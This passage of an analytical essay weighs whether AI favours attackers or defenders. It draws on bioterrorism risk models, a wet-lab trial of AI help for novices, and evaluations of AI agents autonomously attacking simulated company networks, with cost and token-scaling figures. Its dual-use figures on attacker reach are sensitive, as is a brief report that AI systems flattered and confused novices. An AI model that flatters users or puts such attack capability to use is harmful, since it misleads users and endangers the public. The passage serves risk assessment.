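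Toner thinks the buffer could be lengthened by delaying open releases of the most capable models and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance through trials of how much a model helps novices. She doesn't claim the strategy will definitely work. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer. Rapid progress could also bring several new threats at once, and preparing for even one of them would take large, urgent projects.

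### Software and disease

Defending against a disease is slower than fixing software. Once a company has written a fix, it can send copies to connected devices worldwide within days at almost no cost, though some users install it late. A vaccine takes time to develop, test and manufacture, and then has to be given to people one at a time. Protective equipment has to be near the people who need it before they are infected.

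Toner's suggestions for biology reflect these delays. They include stockpiling protective equipment, building infrastructure to produce vaccines quickly, and monitoring for outbreaks. She also suggests work on treatments that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She calls the list a sketch and says she is not a biosecurity expert.

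Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model gives another way to compare fields. In it, growth on both sides helps the attacker first and the defender later if two main conditions hold. Fully covering a point of attack must stop attacks there, and defenders must eventually be able to cover every point. Missiles fired at a warship probably fail the second condition. However many interceptors the ship has, some will miss, and firing too many at once makes them interfere with one another. Suppose each side fires the same number and an interceptor stops its target 90% of the time. On average, one missile gets through if 10 come in and ten get through if 100 come in, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

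| Kind of attack | Can defenders cover every point? | Likely effect of growth on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ground invasion | Yes, because a front has a limited length | Helps attack first, then defence |
| Unknown software flaws | Yes, if they find flaws faster than new ones appear | Helps attack first, then defence |
| Drone swarms | Possibly, because defending drones can hover and coordinate | Helps attack first, then perhaps defence |
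| Missiles against a ship | Probably not | Helps attack |

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for future work. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favour attack, because even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, having better AI than the attacker doesn't protect the defender.

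The answer may depend on whether defenders have to prepare for each pathogen or for each route by which pathogens enter the body. They can't prepare for every pathogen someone might make, but there are only a few routes, and a good mask covers the airborne one whatever the pathogen is. Defenders might eventually be able to cover these routes for nearly everyone, but only by making and distributing huge quantities of physical goods. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine or mask much more than its delivery. Thinking is only part of the work, which reassures people about lone attackers, but this also limits defenders, who have far more people to reach.

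### Defenders who can't keep up

Many of the doubts about this view concern organisations rather than technology. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that attacking with AI is often easier because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination and planning than protecting everything. Defenders need more sophisticated systems, and they must work together and keep adjusting as threats change.

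Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms and public bodies to take years to adopt AI at work. That delay makes this worse, because the same organizations have to use AI to defend themselves.

On the other side, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right about different organisations, since many hospitals lack a technology company's skilled staff and control over its own software.

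Attackers also choose their targets. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants flaws fixed as a single defender, but users install fixes at different speeds. If 99% of 10,000 organisations are fully protected, an attacker still has 100 to choose from. Average protection can therefore improve a lot without helping the victims attackers pick. How much this matters depends on who lags behind, since attacks on 100 hospitals would probably do more harm than attacks on 100 small shops.

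### Is destruction easier than protection?

Herd claims that attackers have a physical advantage because releasing energy is easier than withstanding it. If that is true, there is less reason to hope that equal access to AI makes everyone safer. If $1,000 of AI-assisted work can do damage that costs $1 million to prevent, the defender is still at a disadvantage when both sides have the same system.

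In cyber operations the evidence is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each. Lohn concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. Defenders design the networks, can monitor them, and outnumber attackers. Attackers choose when and whom to strike, while defenders must keep services running reliably and deal with more bureaucracy.

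Lohn's lists include two arguments that seem to contradict each other, that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. Both are true, because an attacker searching across many targets or flaws may need only one opening to start an attack, but must then complete every step of it. A defender who cannot remove every flaw can still add steps, for example by separating a company's payment system from the computers its staff use for email. If both sides have good AI, adding steps may protect a company better than trying to find its last flaw.

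### When the attacker moves first

Equal capability may also give little protection if the outcome depends on who acts first. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of moving first, which they treat as a separate question. Their model also has only one round, in which both sides apply all their effort. They suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they have not studied this in depth. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether two people with equally capable AGIs would be safe from each other.

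Herd's scenario, in which the first AGI owner to attack probably wins, is an example of this situation. Defenders can reduce the danger by spreading out what they need and keeping backups that an attacker can't reach. Those measures take time and money, and the attacker can choose to strike before they are in place.

The gap between attacker and defender mainly affects the probability that an attack succeeds, but the absolute level of capability also affects how much damage a successful attack can do. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of success in each of two worlds. In one, the worst feasible attack shuts down a company for a week, and in the other it starts a pandemic. The gap is the same, but the expected harm is far greater in the second world. Defenders who only keep pace with attackers may therefore face growing harm. To keep expected harm level, they would have to reduce the attackers'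 chance of success as fast as the damage per success grows.

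## Evidence from biology: does physical work still limit a lone attacker?

An epidemic is the clearest case of damage that grows out of proportion to the attacker's effort, but people still do much of the work in biology by hand. If would-be attackers have mainly lacked knowledge, today's AI systems should already have made them far more dangerous, but better answers may change little if the main obstacle has been laboratory skill.

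On written tests, AI overtook most specialists in 2025. SecureBio built its Virology Capabilities Test around the troubleshooting that people normally learn in the lab, and OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists, according to Transformer. SecureBio's Jasper Götting suspects that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they need years of practice to keep so many scattered details in mind. A language model can keep track of those details without that practice, but even if he is right, the user still has to supply the hands-on part of the skill. The question is how much that part matters.

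### Turning a test result into deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how many deaths a given improvement in AI might cause. Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation, and considers only one kind of attack. Up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist group, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Expected deaths per year are the product of six factors:

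> people with the education and money × laboratory success × operational success × willingness to try × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Operational success covers what happens outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.

Righetti identifies three technical barriers (laboratory work, planning and the discovery of suitable viruses) and proposes a test for each. For laboratory work, a randomised trial would have to find that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. For planning, AI would have to help such graduates write an attack plan that expert judges score 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. For discovery, an expert team would have to produce a design that most judges consider comparable to Covid-19.

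Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that protection comes from several imperfect layers, not a single decisive barrier. In their view, losing one layer raises the risk somewhat, and losing two multiplies it. Their description fits a chain of steps better than one dominant bottleneck.

The table gives Righetti's central estimates. Where a cell has three figures, they are for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with enough money.

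| Factor | Baseline | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps discover viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | same | same |
| Laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Operational success | 67% / 26% / 26% | same | same |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
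| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |

Righetti's summary describes the operational figures as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped. But in the detailed calculations, nearly identical figures appear as success rates, which fits the totals better.

Here are the results, with 90% ranges in brackets. The last two rows are the median answers of six specialists who reviewed the work.

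| Result | Baseline | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps discover viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 1.3% (0.17–15%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 50,000 (3,000–984,000) |
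| Specialists: yearly chance | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
| Specialists: expected deaths | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

### More attackers, or worse attacks?

Help with laboratory work and planning multiplies the number of people able to attack by 11, but leaves deaths per epidemic at 2.5 million and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%. Almost all the extra harm comes from more people being able to do what a skilled person could already do.

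Each graduate who tries becomes more dangerous on average, because the chance of making the virus rises from 1% to 11%, but the most harm any one attacker can do stays the same. Even a graduate who succeeded every time would be only about nine times as dangerous as one with an 11% chance.

The yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, which is less than the rise in the number of able people, because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are less inclined to attack. At baseline, someone with a relevant doctorate is ten times as likely to try as a science graduate, partly because they know the option exists and expect to succeed. If we multiply the table's figures for each group, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk at baseline and about a fifth once AI helps everyone.

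Amodei assumes that people with the ability to cause mass death seldom have the motive. Several of Righetti's reviewers argued that technical training makes people less likely to turn to terrorism, while others argued that it makes them more likely. If people were equally willing to attack whatever their level of training, the chance of an epidemic would rise about as fast as the number of people able to cause one.

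Part of the increase also comes from Righetti doubling the estimated willingness of people without doctorates, on the reasoning that more of them will try if they expect to succeed. Without that doubling, the yearly chance calculated from the table is about 0.7%. Several reviewers declined to raise willingness at all, and one called doing so too speculative.

These factors have a much larger effect together than separately. If graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tries each year but the success rate stays at 1%, they stay below 33,000 a year. If both change, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

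Righetti leaves operational success unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower ability of the people who now get through the laboratory stage. The rise from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths therefore comes from the laboratory figures and the greater willingness to try.

Virus discovery is different because it raises expected deaths mainly by making each epidemic deadlier. It raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by only about a quarter, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but nearly quadruples expected deaths. Righetti set the model's higher death toll per epidemic by judgement, so it is not evidence that AI can design deadlier viruses. One reviewer left the estimates unchanged, believing that a known pathogen already meets the standard.

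Righetti also assumes that everyone who succeeds causes an equally deadly epidemic. One reviewer expected people with doctorates in molecular biology to be capable of 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. If so, a tenfold increase in the number of people able to cause an epidemic would add much less harm than the model implies, because nearly all of them would lack doctorates. It would also mean that AI that made novices as good as experts would increase both the number of capable people and the harm each could do.

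### Why the rows don't multiply

Righetti's baseline estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year, although multiplying a 0.15% chance of an epidemic by its 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. The figures differ because Righetti gives each factor a range of values, has a computer draw 100,000 random combinations from those ranges, and reports the median result.

The 2.5 million looks like the average of a lopsided range from 100,000 to 10 million, in which a few enormous epidemics pull the average up. If the range is lognormal (symmetrical on a scale where each step is ten times the last), its middle value is 1 million, and 0.15% of that is 1,500, which is much closer to the reported figure. Rounding and the combining of three groups can account for the remaining difference.

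The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of very lopsided distributions, so they understate expected harm, which is an average. Judging by the width of the ranges, the averages would be around four times as high. The headline figures are therefore too reassuring for anyone who cares mostly about the worst outcomes.

### How much the estimates agree

Righetti also recruited five superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Together with the six specialists, they put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI help. Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

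The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. In a separate 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, Bridget Williams and colleagues questioned 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen Righetti's estimates. Righetti reads their median answers in the closest comparable scenario as a rise from about 0.3% to about 2% a year. Righetti's own baseline is lower, perhaps partly because it leaves out laboratory accidents.

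The two exercises still aren't independent, since Righetti used the survey for several inputs. The medians also don't show how widely the answers differed. Estimates of how often a person could succeed in the laboratory spanned several orders of magnitude. Answers about whether any known design could start an epidemic fell into two clusters, so the median describes neither.

Willingness to try is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti starts from an estimate that about two people in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, but public records miss plots that police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. For one poison, public records suggest about one American incident every three years, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

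### Patience as a limit

The laboratory figures depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from terrorist cases and the survey that, among attackers willing to spend a month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. Roughly half would drop out each time the required effort doubles.

The survey's median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining the two implies that people who keep going for at least six months account for about 85% of graduates' total chance of success. This supports Amodei's suggestion that the work may demand more patience than most attackers have.

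AI could weaken this protection by saving time. On Righetti's figures, the number of people who finish would grow roughly in proportion to the speed of the work. If a year's work took three months, about four times as many people would finish, even if nobody became more patient. But cells would still take time to grow and supplies would still take time to arrive, so a system that sped up only the thinking would save less time.

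### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on laboratory skill. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus, using one not known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI systems ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

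Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and four hours of training in using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials they needed.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did no better, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

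Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues split the later four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, although they put the chance that AI helps at about 85%.

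If AI raised the chance of completing each of three independent tasks 1.4-fold, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. Hong and colleagues estimate only a 1.3-fold gain for the whole core sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. A likely reason is that the same able people tend to pass several tasks, so failures coincide more often than they would if the tasks were independent. The AI was also less useful for some tasks than others.

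### Was it really the hands?

More than half the internet group in the trial managed to grow cells, although specialists had expected this to be hard because it needs careful handling and a trained eye. The trial is therefore not clear proof that hands-on work is the bottleneck.

Many more participants failed at assembling DNA. Part of that task is intellectual, because people have to work out what to order and how the pieces fit together, and the AI systems often gave wrong answers about this. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were about as likely to request the right ones.

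The AI's reasoning errors were therefore part of what stopped these novices, and better systems could avoid such errors. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of them. We don't know how many more novices would have finished with correct instructions, since some would presumably have failed at the lab work instead.

Participants also struggled to use the AI well. Those who used it most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence that AI was helping, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

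Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert can do both, so a system that outscores experts on a test may still help an expert more than a novice. The companies' own tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 support this. According to Transformer, the systems generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

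### What the trial implies for the risk

Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, especially the one for the AI group. This is a reason to be cautious about Righetti's laboratory figures, which rely heavily on similar judgements.

Righetti's laboratory threshold is a rise of ten percentage points. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, that would mean 16.6%, or 2.5 times as many successes. This is within the 95% range for the raw comparison between the groups, which runs up to 2.62 times, but just above the range for the pooled analysis, which runs up to 2.35 times for the core sequence. The AI systems of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the threshold, though the trial was too small to confirm this.

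We can also put the result into Righetti's formula. If AI made everyone without a doctorate 1.3 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by less than a tenth. Even at 2.35 times, the chance would rise by only about a third, because people with doctorates account for most of the baseline risk.

Righetti assumes that AI could double the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates, from 20% to 40%. On the table's figures, that alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by about three-quarters. A trial with novices can't test this assumption, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

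The trial could also overstate or understate what a real attacker could achieve. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and let participants do them separately, so a real attacker would find the work harder. But an attacker might also persist for longer than eight weeks, learn to use AI better, or have a more capable system. The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to these participants using these systems, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for later systems.

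### Computer tests and developers' trials

AI helps people much more when they can finish the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

That is far more than the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, although the two studies used different tasks and measures. A novice working on a computer can often submit the AI's answer unchanged, while a novice in a laboratory has to carry it out and may discover only days later that it was wrong. Even on a computer, AI didn't improve every score. On a set of long-form virology questions, people with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (0.53 against 0.58), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

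Developers have mostly published trials of planning and writing. Anthropic's protocol-writing trials, for example, show that AI improves a written plan, but they don't show whether a beginner could follow it. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, as rare and either short or very small (ten people or fewer).

AI companies are reportedly paying for larger laboratory trials, but no published trial seems to have had novices use the AI systems of 2026, which are much more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. Until someone repeats the experiment with newer systems, a developer that places a model at CB-1, the level for significant help to people with basic training, has to guess how much of the gain on written tasks carries over to laboratory work.

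### What would show that the bottleneck has gone

Righetti describes a suitable trial for the laboratory threshold. It would give 100 science and engineering graduates three months, $100,000 and access to a basic laboratory. They would have to buy their own supplies and complete the whole process, and a second group of researchers would have to be able to replicate the findings. Half the graduates would use the best available AI without refusals, and the rest would use systems no better than those of 2023.

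A trial of that size could miss a real effect. With 50 people in each group, a standard one-sided test would detect a true rise from 1% to 11% only about half the time. Detecting that rise reliably would take more than twice as many people, and a negative result from a smaller trial would offer little reassurance.

Passing Righetti's threshold would show that AI had weakened the barrier, but 89% of graduates would still fail. Adding a third group, trained laboratory workers without AI, would better test whether hands-on skill still limits attackers. If novices with AI completed the whole process about as often as the trained workers, and extra bench training no longer improved the novices' results, hands-on skill would no longer be the limit for that kind of work.

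Warning signs should appear before then. Completion rates can stay near zero even as people get further through the process, so researchers should keep recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did. The first sign of real change might be that heavier AI use starts to predict success, or that most AI users complete DNA assembly and then fail at another step.

Righetti's figures also suggest how much the laboratory barrier now protects people. If everyone in the model could make a virus, and were as willing to try as Righetti assumes people would be with AI's help, the formula would give an epidemic about once every four years, even allowing for operational failures and releases that fizzle out. In the first AI scenario, it gives one about once a century. This calculation stretches uncertain guesses about motivation well beyond their intended range, but it suggests that the rarity of would-be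 mass killers might not be enough protection by itself.

The bottleneck could also disappear without novices getting better at laboratory work. Some companies already run "cloud laboratories", where robots carry out experiments that customers order online. Transformer reports that many bioengineering tasks are still too complex to automate fully. If that changes, a trial in which participants do everything by hand will understate what an attacker could do, and researchers would need to test whether novices can get these laboratories to do the work.

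## Evidence from cyber operations: does one operator's reach grow with computing power?

Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, cell cultures or skilled manual work. An AI agent can do most of the work over a network connection, and it can often tell within seconds whether a step succeeded. If physical work holds back a lone biological attacker, cyber operations should show what AI adds when that limit is mostly gone.

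The operator still needs a way into the target's network, computers to work from, and a way to make money without getting arrested. Defenders may also notice the intrusion and shut it down. But criminals already sell one another stolen access and other services, so an operator can buy much of what the AI doesn't supply.

### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", to measure how far an AI can get without help. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Most recent models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token.

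AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The table adds results that Anterola and colleagues collected for other models.

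| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
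| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per attempt, and some runs of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex also had smaller budgets. GPT-5.5 has two figures because OpenAI reported two completions and AISI reported three. With ten attempts, the difference means very little. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

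Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could also be partly luck, but other results suggest that the newer version was better. It completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the April version was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. A developer can therefore change what an attacker could do without releasing a model under a new name.

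These results roughly fit the chain formula. Suppose every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. Opus 4.6's average of 16 completed steps then implies that it succeeds at each step about 95% of the time and finishes about 22% of attempts, but it finished none. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies a success rate of nearly 98% per step and about 46% of attempts finished, but it finished 30%. Both did a little worse than the formula implies, possibly because a few hard steps stopped many of the attempts, but ten attempts are too few to rule out chance.

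The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because nobody is defending it, it lacks common security tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Later models have done better on more realistic tests too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular is a company that tests the security of AI systems, and one of its tests uses real software and hardware with no flaws planted for the model to find. Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyber, improved on every difficulty level except the highest:

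| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row might mean that the hardest targets contain a bottleneck that neither model has the skill to pass. They might also mean that Astra is close to succeeding and needs another modest improvement, since a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure partial progress.

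### What extra computing power buys

What an operator can do depends on how many tokens they can afford as well as on the model they use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Extra tokens let an agent explore more, check its work and recover from errors.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 20 points, to reach 50%, would take about 13 times as many tokens, or 650 million.

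So money buys success, but at a worsening price. An operator who spends it on more targets may do much better. Suppose an attempt costs $10, which is about what AISI paid on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and succeeds 30% of the time. These are the results for an operator who first has $1,000 and then $10,000:

| How the operator spends the money | Targets | Chance of success at each | Expected break-ins |
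|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, one $10 attempt per target | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| $10,000, one $100 attempt per target | 100 | 48% | 48 |
| $10,000, one $10 attempt per target | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

An operator who spends ten times as much gets ten times as many break-ins by attacking more organisations, but only 1.6 times as many by making longer attempts on the same ones. Ten separate $10 attempts on each of the original targets could do better than one long attempt, but would yield at most 100 break-ins, one for each target. One operator's reach can therefore grow in proportion to computing power, while the chance of breaking into any particular target grows slowly.

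The proportional growth depends on finding enough equally weak targets. If the operator breaches the weakest organisations first, the success rate will decline as the remaining targets get harder. The operator also has to get into each network, a step that AISI's simulated attack does not include, and has to complete the first hundred intrusions without drawing attention before starting the next nine hundred.

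Spending more per attempt lets an operator take on longer tasks. In AISI's tests, the best models could complete, with 80% success, cyber tasks that take an expert about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. The budget grew twentyfold and the task length sevenfold, which corresponds to an exponent *b* of about 0.65 if we measure capability by money spent and use task length as a stand-in for harm.

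Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. AISI estimates that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster when it tests models with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Safety tests with small budgets can therefore understate both what a well-funded attacker could do and how fast that is changing.

These costs are low compared with those of professional labour. AISI reports that an attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 when it used all 100 million tokens. If a model that finishes 6 times in 10 cost the same, each completed attack would cost about $140, compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI estimated that an attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, though neither got as far as Opus 4.6. AISI expects agents to need billions of tokens for tasks that would take a person a week.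 Each billion would cost about $850 at the Opus price, which a lone criminal could afford.

### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

Tests on simulated networks don't show how many people would attack or how much damage they would do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate both with SaferAI's four factors. They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of infrastructure.

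For each kind of attack, they first estimate the yearly damage without useful AI. They break the attack into stages from a standard industry catalogue and assume that every included stage must succeed. Then they use benchmark results to re-estimate each factor, first for the best systems of October 2025 and then for a hypothetical system that solves every problem in both benchmarks.

Nine human specialists made these estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. They gave their answers, discussed them in a workshop and answered again. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different invented specialists. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible ones.

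The AI systems of October 2025 increased estimated damage in seven of the nine models, with the largest relative rise in phishing by amateurs. The hypothetical better system increased it further. Neither beginners nor experts consistently gained more.

Murray and colleagues attribute the increase in harm to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of that factor's increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per attack, total harm would rise eightfold, which is three doublings. Two of those come from damage, so damage would account for two-thirds of the increase. By this measure, no single factor drove the increase across the nine models, and a factor that mattered a lot for one kind of attack often mattered little for another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attempts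 would raise the risk of arrest and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them.

Damage fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts expected the AI of 2025 to slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That is plausible, since a highly skilled person can lose time checking a weaker assistant's work.

But Murray and colleagues also trace part of the fall to the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as a ransom payment, the model calculates the average as

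> (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

In an invented example, the lowest, most likely and highest payments without AI are $0.1 million, $1 million and $20 million. The average is about $4 million because the rare huge payment pulls it up. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely payment to $1.2 million, but gives a narrow range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The model's average falls by 70%, to $1.2 million, even though the expert expected the most likely payment to rise. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attacker less dangerous.

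The human specialists gave much higher estimates of the risk than the simulated ones. For ransomware against small companies, their estimates of the increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times as high. The two groups' estimates of probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower by as much as 70%. Three of the four factors multiplied to estimate total harm are quantities, so these differences compound. If a simulated expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% too low, the estimate of total harm would be too low by a factor of about 11.

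The number of attempts per attacker is one of these quantities, so the finding that it was never the largest driver relies mostly on estimators who tended to give low answers for this kind of factor. They were also judging AI systems from before any model had completed the 32-step attack. Murray and colleagues present all the results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

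### How many attacks can one person launch?

Anterola and colleagues raise the possibility that the number of attempts could become much more important if AI can run attacks by itself at machine speed. They suggest that the volume of attacks may then depend on the AI's capabilities instead of on how many people want to attack. One operator could launch orders of magnitude more attacks than a person working by hand.

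Their main calculation leaves this possibility out. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defence. For comparison, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to the compromise of an entire country's systems. For each kind, they calculate the harm that AI adds as

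> extra attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

For ransomware against large organisations, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that an AI as capable as Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, or 10%, and that 60% of these succeed, the rate at which the newer version completed AISI's test. The extra attempts add $12 billion to the yearly total.

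With similar assumptions for the other nine kinds, the total comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model. For other release conditions, they multiply this by an assumed level of exposure:

| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure, compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
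| Anyone, but with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | close to 0 | under $0.01 billion |

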